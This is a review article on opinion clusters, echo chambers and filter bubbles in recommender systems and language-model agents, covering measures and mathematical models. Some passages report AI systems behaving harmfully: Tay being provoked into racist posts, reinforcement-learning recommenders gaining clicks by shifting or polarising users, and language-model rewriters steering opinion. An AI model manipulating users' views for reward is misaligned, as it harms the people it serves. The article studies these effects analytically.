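# Opinion Clusters and Echo Chambers in AI Agents and Learning Systems

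## What opinion clusters and echo chambers are, and how they are measured

Recommender systems, chatbots and language-model agents learn from the people they interact with, and some learn from each other. A recommender system is software that chooses what each user sees by predicting what that user will engage with. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose what to say or do, often with a persona and a memory. If these systems learn mainly from people or agents with similar opinions, they may sort people, or themselves, into opinion clusters, which are sets of people, models or agents whose opinions are closer to each other's than to those of the rest. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they disagree about what counts as evidence of it.

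The best-known early case is a single chatbot, Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft gave it the profile of a young American woman and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes Tay as able to store and search typical conversations and use them to rank possible replies. Users deliberately provoked it, and within hours it was posting racist abuse, praise of Hitler and a claim that the Moon landings were a hoax. Microsoft took the account offline after sixteen hours. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users.

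It is uncertain how much of this was learning. According to Fortune (2016), at least part of the problem seemed to be that Tay was designed to repeat users' statements back to them, which is not the same as acquiring an opinion. Tay was built on the technology of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that had 20 million registered users in China and, by all accounts, behaved well there. Neff and Nagy emphasise that functionally similar code produced very different results. The contrast is suggestive but weak evidence, because there are only two systems, the Chinese networks were less public, and Tay faced an organised campaign. It still raises the questions of how a learning system develops when one group supplies its input, and whether many systems that learn from different groups would diverge.

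### What can cluster, and how a system learns

Opinions can cluster among users, models or agents. Users of the same system may drift apart because it shows them different things. Models may drift apart because they learn from different groups of people, as Tay and XiaoIce did. Agents that talk to one another may form camps without any human in the conversation. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated thousands of such agents arguing about gun control, abortion and party allegiance in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*. Evidence about one of these cases transfers badly to the others because people already have convictions and get news outside the system, while models interact only if someone connects them. An agent may also change its stated opinion because of a bias in its underlying language model, regardless of what other agents wrote.

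A learning agent, in the broad sense, is any system whose later behaviour depends on earlier interactions. This can happen through retraining, stored memory, or the text in a model's context.

In retraining, a developer collects records of what users did or approved of and adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The change lasts and affects every later user of that model. Recommender systems do this when they refit their predictions to new clicks, which creates a feedback loop in which the system's output changes the behaviour it then learns from. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) describes the cycle as recommendation, response, refined preferences and new recommendation.

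Stored memory does not change the model's weights. The software saves notes or old conversations in a separate file and inserts the relevant ones into the model's input when the user returns. The effect is therefore usually limited to one user or one agent, and deleting the file undoes it. Tay's bank of conversations was somewhat similar, but it seems to have been shared by all users.

Learning from context is the least lasting of the three. A language model bases its next reply on the text in its context, including the user's earlier messages or other agents' recent posts. In the simulation by Piao and colleagues, an agent received its neighbours' messages and then reported its opinion again on a five-step scale from left to right. The model's weights did not change, so a fresh prompt would erase the new opinions. "The agents polarised" is therefore a weaker claim about such a simulation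 than about models whose weights have changed.

One kind of retraining matters especially for chatbots. Preference fine-tuning is further training of a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable. A common version assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

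$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%. The developer fits the scores to the recorded choices, then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Some methods skip the separate scores and adjust the model directly from the pairs. The formula doesn't account for who made each choice, so if every judge belongs to one party, the model learns that party's taste as if it were quality. If the developer pools feedback from all user groups before training any model on it, the scores are a compromise that depends on how many choices each group contributed.

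### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the term "echo chamber" into the debate about the internet in a 2001 book, and the entrepreneur and activist Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in 2011. Pariser illustrated the idea with two friends who searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one of whom got investment information while the other got news. In *Filter bubble*, Bruns (2019) complains that neither Sunstein nor Pariser clearly defined their term, so that later researchers had to supply their own definitions and often measured different things.

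Definitions of echo chambers and filter bubbles conflict. In *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media*, Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues (2021) say that members of an echo chamber exclude and discredit outside voices, whereas in a filter bubble those voices are merely missing, probably by accident. By this distinction, counter-evidence can break up a filter bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. Bruns instead says that an echo chamber forms when people preferentially connect with each other, and a filter bubble forms when they preferentially communicate with each other. Neither of Bruns's definitions requires an algorithm, although Pariser's complaint was about algorithms.

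These terms are more workable when their definitions take account of causes. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly encounter opinions like their own, which strengthens their views. A filter bubble forms when automatic personalisation narrows what one person sees. Turning off the personalisation would end a filter bubble, but an echo chamber would remain if its members had chosen each other. An opinion cluster requires neither, since people can agree without ever having met. It should be called a tribe only if its members also favour one another.

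How a study defines an echo chamber strongly affects what it finds. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, sorted 129 studies of social media by result: 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 were mixed, and 26 gave little or no support. Studies that looked for like-minded ties in platform data tended to find echo chambers, while surveys, and studies of everything a person reads and watches, tended not to. The 76 studies are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the review counts finding users clustered around shared beliefs or attributes as support. Such findings show opinion clusters, which few would deny exist on Twitter.

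Bruns makes the same objection. A study of a partisan hashtag will find partisans, but those people also follow football and talk to relatives. They would be cut off from other views only if they both sought out agreement and avoided disagreement, and most people seem to do little to avoid disagreement. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey that he cites, only 23% of American Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs.

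### Why homophily and social influence are hard to separate

Like-minded people can end up connected through homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people, or through social influence, the tendency to become similar to the people one has ties with. Both produce a network in which neighbours agree, but the cause affects which remedies will work. For example, persuading people to follow more varied accounts does little if the accounts they follow never changed their minds.

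The order in which two people express an opinion doesn't establish that one influenced the other. Suppose Ana posts against a new tax, and a month later her friend Ben comes out against it too. Ana may have convinced him. Or the two may have become friends because both run small businesses, which the tax falls on, and Ana read about it first. In that case Ana's earlier opinion predicts Ben's later one although she had no effect on him. A researcher who knew about the businesses could compare business owners only with each other, but often nobody has recorded the trait that brought two people together.

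*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that homophily, influence and the direct effect of a person's own traits are normally mixed together in such data. Separating them takes strong assumptions about how the process works, or about how completely the researcher has measured the relevant traits. The paper's examples also show that asymmetries between friends cannot identify a causal effect. If Ben names Ana as a friend and Ana does not name Ben, a lopsided statistical association between them does not prove that influence runs mainly from Ana to Ben. Copying among friends can also make an enduring trait correlate with a choice to which it has no natural connection. If people in each town copy their neighbours, towns will come to differ in taste, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that something about the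 town causes the taste.

Experiments can separate the effect of influence from the effect of agents choosing their contacts. An experimenter can randomly assign who meets whom, fix the ties so that only influence can operate, or fix the opinions so that only the choice of contacts can. This is easy with simulated agents but usually impossible on a live network of deployed agents. A live network also has an additional common cause to account for, because agents that run on the same language model may agree before they interact.

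### Measuring opinions and ties

Three outcomes need separate names. Polarisation is the movement of opinions into opposed and distant camps. (Affective polarisation is something else, dislike between the camps, which can grow while opinions stay put.) Homogenisation is a loss of diversity in which all opinions move towards one view. And a population can shift in one direction while keeping all its differences. With opinions on a scale from -1 to +1, four people are enough to show how the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, respond:

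| Outcome | Opinions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | -0.6, -0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Polarisation | -0.9, -0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Homogenisation | -0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Common shift | -0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The mean alone misses polarisation and homogenisation in this example, and the standard deviation alone misses the common shift.

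A large spread does not prove that there are camps, because opinions scattered evenly along the whole scale also have one. *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires* (2026) uses a bimodality coefficient, which looks at the shape of the distribution:

$$BC = \frac{g_1^2 + 1}{g_2 + 3}$$

Here $g_1$ is the skewness, or lopsidedness, and $g_2$ is the excess kurtosis, which compares the weight of the tails with that of a bell curve. A bell curve scores 0.33, an even spread scores about 0.56, and two equal camps, each holding a single opinion, score 1. That score stays at 1 no matter how close the two opinions are, so the coefficient cannot replace the standard deviation.

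For separately trained models the measuring can stop there, with the distance between their answers to the same questions, because there are no ties to count. Users and agents have ties, and the simplest statistic is the share of ties that stay within a camp. Take two equal camps with four ties inside each and two ties across. Eight of the ten ties are same-camp, which is 80%. Chance alone would produce half, though, so the 80% needs a baseline. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed measures of assortative mixing, the tendency of connected nodes to be alike. For camps, the assortativity coefficient takes the observed share, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest excess possible:

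$$r = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6$$

Zero means ties are unrelated to camp, and 1 means no tie crosses between camps. The numerator alone, here 0.3, is the modularity, another common statistic. Analysts often compute modularity for communities that an algorithm has found from the ties themselves. These communities have dense internal ties by construction, so analysts still have to check whether opinions differ between them.

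The baseline matters most when camps differ in size. The E-I index, which *Are we always in strife?* (2022) applies to Australian Twitter alongside assortativity, is the number of external ties minus internal ties, divided by the total. In the example, the index is (2 - 8)/10 = -0.6, the negative of the assortativity. If one camp instead holds 90% of the people and everyone forms ties at random, about 82% of ties will be within a camp and the E-I index will be -0.64. This suggests more segregation than in the example, even though nobody prefers either camp. The assortativity is 0, which correctly indicates no preference. *DSP* (2025), a paper on measures of structural polarisation, lists an adaptive version of the E-I index that accounts for unequal groups.

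Assortativity does not measure how far apart the camps' opinions are. In the ten-tie example it is 0.6 whether the camps hold opinions of +0.1 and -0.1 or of +1 and -1. Treating opinions as numbers does not help. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes using a correlation coefficient across ties for traits such as age or income, but a correlation does not change when every opinion is multiplied by ten. Segregation (the sorting of ties) and polarisation (the distance between opinions) therefore need separate measures.

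Zhao and colleagues measure segregation and polarisation separately. Their homophily index has the same form as the calculation above, but it counts a tie as like-minded when the two opinions lie within a set distance, 0.45 in their simulations. Every tie in the ±0.1 society meets that test, including the two between the camps, so the index reaches its maximum of 1. A society in complete agreement would also score 1. A high value can therefore mean segregation or consensus, and only their polarisation index, built from the opinion distances between all pairs of agents, can distinguish the two. They warn that the indices are not equivalent, and in their model either segregation or polarisation can come first.

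The label on a published score is a poor guide to what it measures. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021) measures echo chambers by the similarity between users and their neighbours, and polarisation by random walks, which show roughly how readily a path from account to account crosses to the other side. That polarisation score describes the network, so two camps with nearly the same opinions could still score high on it. Results also depend on the kind of tie studied. Among the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, one of Catalan politics found segregated communities in the network of parliamentary relations on Twitter but not in the retweet network.

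Measured once, all of these statistics describe a group at a single moment. An echo chamber is also supposed to strengthen its members' opinions. To test this, a researcher has to measure the same people or agents before and after a period of contact with like-minded others, preferably alongside a comparison group whose contacts have more varied opinions.

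## Mathematical models of opinion clusters and of the loop between recommender and user

Groups can split into opinion clusters without a recommendation algorithm, and sociologists and mathematicians had described several ways this can happen before social media existed. Most of this work uses agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following set rules to see what happens to the group. Later models add a recommender to the same rules, and many of their findings about recommenders depend on the rules they started from.

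### Averaging, stubbornness and bounded confidence

In DeGroot's averaging model, from 1974, everyone has an opinion $x$, and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of all opinions, including their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, and each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose two equally large camps hold opinions of +1 and -1, and everyone gives 99% of their weight to their own camp. After one round of averaging the camps are at ±0.98, and after two they are at ±0.96. The gap shrinks by 2% a round and halves in about 34 rounds, so even extreme homophily only delays agreement. The camps would stay apart only if they gave each other no weight at all. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), Dandekar and colleagues prove more generally that repeated averaging never polarises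 a population, however homophilous it is.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds stubbornness. Each person keeps returning to their initial opinion with weight $\lambda_i$:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ for everyone, the two camps settle at about ±0.93 instead of meeting in the middle. If they give each other 10% of their weight instead of 1%, they settle at about ±0.56. The disagreement is permanent, but nobody can end up outside the range of initial opinions, because every opinion is still an average of them.

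Hegselmann and Krause's bounded-confidence model gets clusters in another way. Agents average only over opinions within a set distance of their own and ignore the rest. Take six agents with opinions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.25, the lower three hear only each other and move to 0.1, while the upper three move to 0.8. They are then 0.7 apart and never hear each other again. With a threshold of 0.52 all six agree after four updates:

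| Update | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.65, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.275, 0.625, 0.75, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.45, 0.45, 0.6, 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 |

The outcome depends on the agents at 0.2 and 0.7, which are 0.5 apart. At a threshold of 0.52, they influence each other and gradually pull their neighbours in. At 0.49 they don't, and the same two clusters form as at 0.25. A small change in the threshold, which is hard to measure in real people, therefore determines whether the agents stay divided or all agree.

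Opinions also do not polarise, in the sense of moving further apart, as the two clusters form. The standard deviation falls slightly, from 0.36 to 0.35, and the most extreme agents become more moderate. A model needs an additional assumption for opinions to move outwards. Dandekar and colleagues use biased assimilation, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, with a strength $b$. Their network has two islands, and a tie within an island is $h$ times as likely as a tie across islands. Opinions converge if $b$ is below $2/(h+1)$, stay apart if it is between that value and 1, and polarise if it is 1 or more. With $h = 3$, the lower limit is 0.5. More homophily (a higher $h$) lowers that limit and so makes agreement harder to reach, but polarisation begins at $b = 1$ whatever the value of $h$.

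### Changing ties and learning from approval

The models so far keep the weights or the threshold fixed, but social media users can unfollow people. Zhao and colleagues add unfollowing to the Hegselmann-Krause model. They simulate 500 agents who each follow about 15 others and also see ten recommended posts per round. Opinions range from -1 to +1, and each agent moves at a speed $\alpha$ towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of its own opinion. With probability $q$ it also unfollows one account whose opinion lies outside that range and follows whoever wrote a recommended post that it agrees with.

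Whether polarisation or segregation comes first depends on whether opinions or ties change faster. With random recommendations and $q = 0.025$, agents at $\alpha = 0.05$ split into camps before they had changed many ties, so polarisation came first. At $\alpha = 0.005$, opinions moved so slowly that the agents sorted their ties before they polarised. A snapshot of a real network taken after both have happened doesn't show which came first.

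In *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, Banisch and Olbrich (2017) model agents that learn by reinforcement, without assuming bounded confidence or any tendency to move away from opponents. An agent expresses an opinion, then values it more if neighbours approve and less if they disapprove. This can divide a population. Suppose that approval counts as +1 and disapproval as -1, and that four out of five of an agent's neighbours belong to its own community, which favours opinion A, while everyone outside favours B. Expressing A then brings an average reward of 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6, and expressing B brings -0.6. For an agent in the other community, these rewards are reversed. Both communities become more and more convinced, and no individual gains by switching. If only half of the neighbours belonged to the agent's own community, both opinions would bring an average reward of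 0 and neither conviction would form.

Banisch and Olbrich find that groups can form strong opposing convictions in connected networks of sufficiently high modularity, and derive conditions under which this division of opinion is stable. Their mechanism is especially interesting for learning agents because it works through approval alone, without arguments or evidence. But the network must already be divided into communities, and the model doesn't explain how those communities formed.

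### One user and one recommender

A recommender can keep opinions apart even when the social rules strongly favour agreement. In the voter model, agents copy other agents, and any finite population eventually agrees. *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (2022) adds personalised information based on each agent's own history. The population then either reaches consensus or stays divided among several opinions, depending on the strength of that information.

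The feed's own contribution is easier to see if users' opinions don't change. Suppose a recommender starts two topics, A and B, with one point each. It shows them in proportion to their points, and a topic gains a point whenever the user clicks on it. All users are identical and equally likely to click on either topic when shown it. The first click is equally likely to go to A or B. If it goes to A, A has two of the three points, and the next click goes to A with probability 2/3. After another click on A, the probability is 3/4.

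After any number of clicks, every possible split between A and B is equally likely. After 100 clicks, slightly more than half of the users have clicked on one topic at least 75 times. Some users have a feed that is nearly all A, and others have one that is nearly all B. These are filter bubbles but not opinion clusters, because the users started out identical and their convictions haven't changed. An analyst who inferred preferences from the clicks would still find two very different kinds of user.

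With a small shared preference, the same rule gives identical users the same feed in the long run instead of different ones. If every user clicks on A 60% of the time and on B 40% of the time, A's share of each user's feed approaches 100%.

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, let the feed change the user's opinion as well. Their user has an opinion $o$ between -1 and +1 on one issue, and in each round receives an article whose position $p$ is either +1 or -1. The opinion then becomes

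$$o(t+1) = \alpha\, o(0) + \beta\, o(t) + \gamma\, p(t)$$

where the three weights add up to 1 and stand for prejudice, memory and new information. The user clicks on the article with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,o\,p$. Someone at 0.3 therefore clicks on 65% of the positive articles and 35% of the negative ones.

The recommender knows only the clicks. It tries both positions once, and from then on compares the share of clicks that each has earned. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it shows the more successful position, and otherwise the other one. Once one position stays ahead, the user's expected opinion settles at

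$$\frac{\alpha\, o(0) \pm \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

with a plus sign if positive articles won and a minus sign if negative ones did. In one of their simulations, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.15, the initial opinion is 0.3, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The formula then gives +0.6 or -0.3, compared with 0.15 if the articles are chosen at random. The same person can thus end up on either side of the issue, depending on a few early clicks. The system earns clicks on about 77% of articles on the positive path and 64% on the negative one, against 50% with random articles.

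A population of such users would form two clusters without any of them meeting. Strong prejudices prevent this, because a user whose initial opinion is extreme enough can only move in that direction. In most settings that Rossi and colleagues tried, users' opinions ended up more extreme than they began.

The model cautiously assumes that a headline influences users whether or not they click on it. Users therefore don't shield themselves from opposing news, and their bias affects their opinions only because the recommender learns from it. However, the articles take only two positions and users have no other source of news, so the recommender controls everything they read on the issue.

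*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models interests instead of opinions and allows them to grow without limit. The user has an interest score $\mu$ for every item and clicks on an item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. The simulation has 100 items with initial scores between -1 and 1, so the initial click probabilities are between 27% and 73%. The system shows five items per round. Clicking on an item changes its score by $\delta$, and ignoring it changes the score by $-\delta$, where each item has its own $\delta$ between -0.01 and 0.01. A click makes the next click on that item more likely if $\delta$ is positive, while a negative $\delta$ means the user tires of the item.

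Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. Their main theorem is that interest in an item shown repeatedly is certain to degenerate if, on average, a sufficiently high interest keeps rising by at least some fixed amount per round and a sufficiently low one keeps falling. Much of the conclusion is already in these conditions. In the simplest version of the model, an interest $\mu$ becomes $(1+k)\mu + b$ after each round. With $k = 0.01$ it grows exponentially, and with $k = -0.01$ it returns to a fixed level. Whether real interests grow or return to a fixed level is an empirical question, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly.

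They then compared how fast five recommenders changed the user's interests over 5,000 rounds. The one that showed items at random was the slowest. Two standard learning algorithms were faster, and a system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests was faster still. The fastest system ignored current interests and picked the items with the highest $\delta$. All except the random one soon narrowed the feed to about five items. A more accurate recommender therefore did more harm, as measured by the speed of change. Adding a little randomness to the accurate one sped up the change further, because it helped the system discover items that reinforced themselves even faster. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the change.

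Jiang and colleagues model a single user, so their "echo chamber" is the reinforcement of one person's interest and involves no group.

Their fastest recommender gains clicks by changing the user. This can happen without a developer intending it, because reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time, and changing the user can increase that total. Suppose a user clicks on item X with probability 0.6 and on item Y with probability 0.4, but seeing Y once raises the chance of a click on later items to 0.9. Over ten rounds, showing X every time gets 6 clicks on average, while starting with Y gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5. A system that maximises only the next click therefore shows X, while one that maximises total clicks starts with Y.

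*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple reinforcement-learning recommender learned to polarise its users. They assumed that seeing opposing political views makes people more extreme, as a 2018 study of social media users had found. Their result depends heavily on this assumption, because the recommender can exploit only the reactions programmed into the simulated users. Sparr then trained systems with rewards designed to polarise or depolarise simulated users, but doesn't argue that any platform does this, or even that current models of users are good enough for it.

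### Recommenders in a network

With many users, the outcome also depends on what the recommender compares. User-based collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar histories chose. *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) varies how strongly such a system favours similar users and popular items. The model has three regimes: disorder, consensus on one item, and, when both biases are large, division into groups that each concentrate on a single item. Between disorder and division there is a region in which recommendations are personalised but no filter bubbles form. The model also reproduced the behaviour of listeners on the music platform last.fm. Most of this literature is less closely tied to data, though these data concern musical taste rather than political convictions.

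Matrix factorisation instead compresses everyone's clicks into a short list of numbers for each user and each item, and predicts interest from how well the two lists match. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model such a system adapting to feedback from users who gradually drift towards whatever it recommends. Users' interests can then narrow towards the recommended content. We can't tell from these two models which method is safer, because their users behave differently. Dandekar and colleagues compare several algorithms on the same users. An algorithm that always recommends the most relevant item polarises all of them, whereas two algorithms that start from a random item the user liked polarise only those who already assimilate information in a biased way.

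Some systems recommend people instead of content, which changes the network itself. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus and colleagues simulated networks of 400 users, 500 times for each setting, and compared the outcome with and without a recommender. They independently varied how often users shared their community's opinion and how separate the communities were. Recommenders consistently strengthened echo chambers when users mostly agreed with their communities but many ties still connected the communities. When users did not initially share their community's opinion, the effect was very small or reversed. In networks that were already sharply divided, two of the algorithms reduced the similarity between neighbours because they could recommend people from distant parts of the network.

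In the model by Cinus and colleagues, a user's choice of whom to unfollow matters far more than the algorithm's choice of whom to suggest. In the most favourable of the four extreme cases they tabulate, users who accepted a recommendation dropped one of their old ties at random, and one common recommender raised the correlation between users' opinions and the average opinion of the people they follow by only 0.02 or 0.08, depending on the rule for how opinions changed. When users instead tended to drop the people they disagreed with most, the increase was 0.42 or 0.76.

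Chueca Del Cerro (2026), in *The echoes from social media*, seems to contradict Cinus and colleagues on the role of the starting network. In her agent-based model, filtering has the most effect when the network starts out random and people have varied contacts. The results probably differ because her filter selects information, while theirs selects contacts. A content filter can narrow what people see even when their contacts are varied, and it has the most to remove in that case. A recommender that suggests friends of friends has no bias to amplify in a random network. Chueca Del Cerro also found that echo chambers present at the start did not necessarily last.

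The effect of systems that recommend people to connect with also depends on the kind of similarity they use. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026) compares suggestions based on similar opinions with suggestions based on shared connections. Either can polarise the population if the preference for similarity is strong enough. Polarisation is greatest and sets in suddenly when similarity of opinion dominates. The network is less likely to fragment when shared connections count for more.

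Zhao and colleagues make a similar comparison, but also examine how the system reaches its final state. When opinions and ties change at comparable speeds, recommending posts close to the user's opinion makes segregation appear before polarisation, while recommending posts by people with many shared connections more typically makes polarisation appear first. The algorithm has less effect on the final state. The forces they calculate on an agent's opinion are nearly the same for random, opinion-based and connection-based recommendations, and depend mainly on how opinions are already distributed.

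Reposting more clearly affects where these societies end up. Populations that segregated first almost always reached consensus without reposting, but a substantial share finished in separate camps when agents could repost. An account that a follower agrees with can repost something the follower disagrees with, and the follower may then unfollow the account. Reposting raised the number of such changes in ties by 34% in the populations that segregated first. A feature that shows agents posts from beyond their contacts can therefore help separate people, at least if they respond to posts they disagree with by unfollowing whoever shared them.

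### Models in which users converge or shift together

Other models of the same feedback loop end in homogenisation. The best known is *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), by Chaney and colleagues. They use "algorithmic confounding" to mean the loop's effect on the data the recommender learns from. Their simulated users have fixed preferences but know only roughly how much they would like each item, and they pay more attention to items near the top of the list. They found that confounding made users' behaviour more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without making the users better off. *T-RECS* (2021) replicates the set-up and isolates the loop's effect by comparing systems trained once with systems retrained repeatedly.

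The assumptions explain much of why these results differ from those of models in which users end up divided. Users here cannot become more extreme, because their preferences never change. They rely on the recommender because they are uncertain, and a system that learns from all of them together will steer many towards the same items.

Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the most similar other user and compute the Jaccard similarity of their histories, which is the number of items both have used divided by the number at least one has used. If two people have each used ten items and share five, the similarity is 5/15, or about 0.33. An increase in this measure shows that similar users have become more alike, but not that dissimilar users have, so the result is compatible with users forming tighter clusters.

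Deciding which users count as similar is a further difficulty. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that Chaney and colleagues judge similarity by the algorithm's own representation of users, which changes at each retraining. The 2021 paper instead paired users by their true preferences, in largely the same simulation, and no longer found that every recommender homogenised users more than ideal recommendations did. Both definitions are reasonable, so the disagreement is more worrying than a simple mistake would be.

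Averages can also hide which users the loop affects most. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), the loop generally had a stronger effect on users from the minority group. One would expect this if the system learned mostly from the majority.

*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) presents a model in which users' feeds narrow and users grow more similar. Users in the model favour recommendations that match their existing interests, and each reaction moves their interests towards or away from the item's category. The paper describes both narrowing and homogenisation as inevitable, but its proofs assume that social ties have no influence and that users have no tendency to rate leniently. The proof of homogenisation also requires users to share a strong interest in one category from the start. That category must contain the most items for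 the shared interest to keep drawing them together.

An AI system can also shift a population's opinions by rewriting people's messages, without recommending anything. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to abortion and feminism and less favourable to atheism. Models from different companies showed largely similar biases.

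They then put such a rewriter into the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so that people react to the rewritten opinions of their neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewriter turns an opinion $x$ into

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the opinion that it leaves unchanged, and $m$ says how much of the original survives. Mathematically this is the same as giving everyone an additional neighbour who always holds opinion $\nu$. If all people are equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the average opinion shifts by

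$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

times the average change that the rewriter makes to people's initial opinions in a single pass. Take a population with an average of 0.4, and let $\nu = 0.7$, $m = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. One pass of rewriting moves the average by only 0.03. Because people absorb the rewritten opinions, and the system rewrites what they say next, the average eventually rises by almost 0.09, to about 0.49.

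The rewriter pulls everyone towards the same point, so it mainly causes a common shift, with some homogenisation. In the earlier example of two stubborn camps, placing this rewriter between them would reduce the lasting gap from 93% of the original gap to about 68%.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with rewriting rules estimated from Gemma's edits. When 60% of users adopted the system, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-pass bias, and it was larger for less stubborn populations. The users' opinions were simulated, so the 8.9 figure depends on the model and its settings. The result also requires the bias to point in the same direction for most users. A rewriter that exaggerated what each user already thought would push the camps apart.

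A platform can influence that direction. When Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, the context it supplied for posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side. The lean was no longer statistically significant after they removed the model's guideline to challenge mainstream narratives.

### Remedies tested only in models

Adding randomness to recommendations can weaken the feedback loop, but it also reduces the clicks gained from personalisation. By Rossi and colleagues' formulas, for a user with no initial prejudice and the settings used above, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.25 reduces the distortion of the user's opinion from 0.45 to 0.25 and the additional clicks from about 20 percentage points to 6. The platform loses more than two thirds of its gain to remove less than half of the distortion, so it is doubtful that many platforms would choose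 this voluntarily.

Jiang and colleagues favour continuous exploration and a growing supply of new items. If the supply grows fast enough, the system can limit how often it shows each item, and no single interest has to grow without limit. In their simulations this worked for random recommendations and for both learning algorithms, but not for the two systems with perfect knowledge, which kept returning to the same items. The remedy also assumes that new items are new to the user in content. If a thousand new videos all make the same political argument, the user's interest in that argument can keep growing.

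Another approach is to require diversity. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, consider a user whose preferences depend on past choices, and a recommender that must keep those choices above a minimum level of variety. They give an algorithm whose total shortfall, compared with the best policy in a suitable class of varied ones, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Their proof also assumes that the user always has some minimum willingness to choose any item on offer, which is implausible for a committed partisan. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (2023) studies a cap and a tax on polarisation, and tests them on film ratings, where the groups are people who like romances, thrillers or horror films.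 The paper notes that filter bubbles in film are probably less harmful than those in political news.

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024) models creators who adjust their work in response to their audiences and users who drift towards what they see. More diverse recommendations led to less diversity among creators and more polarisation in the long run, whereas more closely targeted ones reduced polarisation. A plausible reason is that creators who all reach the same mixed audience have no niche to serve. However, the paper's measure of polarisation rises both when creators split into two opposite camps and when they all become the same, so part of the reported polarisation may be homogenisation.

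Cinus and colleagues studied recommenders that suggest people to follow, and replaced some of the suggestions with random users, popular users or users with different opinions. Suggesting people with different opinions worked best, and replacing even a small share of suggestions reversed the recommender's effect. They concede that real users might be unlikely to follow people they disagree with. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) proposes that the recommender take account of the social network. Tang and colleagues describe four measures that reduce narrowing and homogenisation but make recommendations less accurate. Zhao and colleagues propose changing the algorithm as a debate develops. It would begin with content-based suggestions and make reposts less prominent, and later base suggestions on shared connections. They haven't tested this schedule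 on a real platform, and using it would require knowing which stage a debate had reached.

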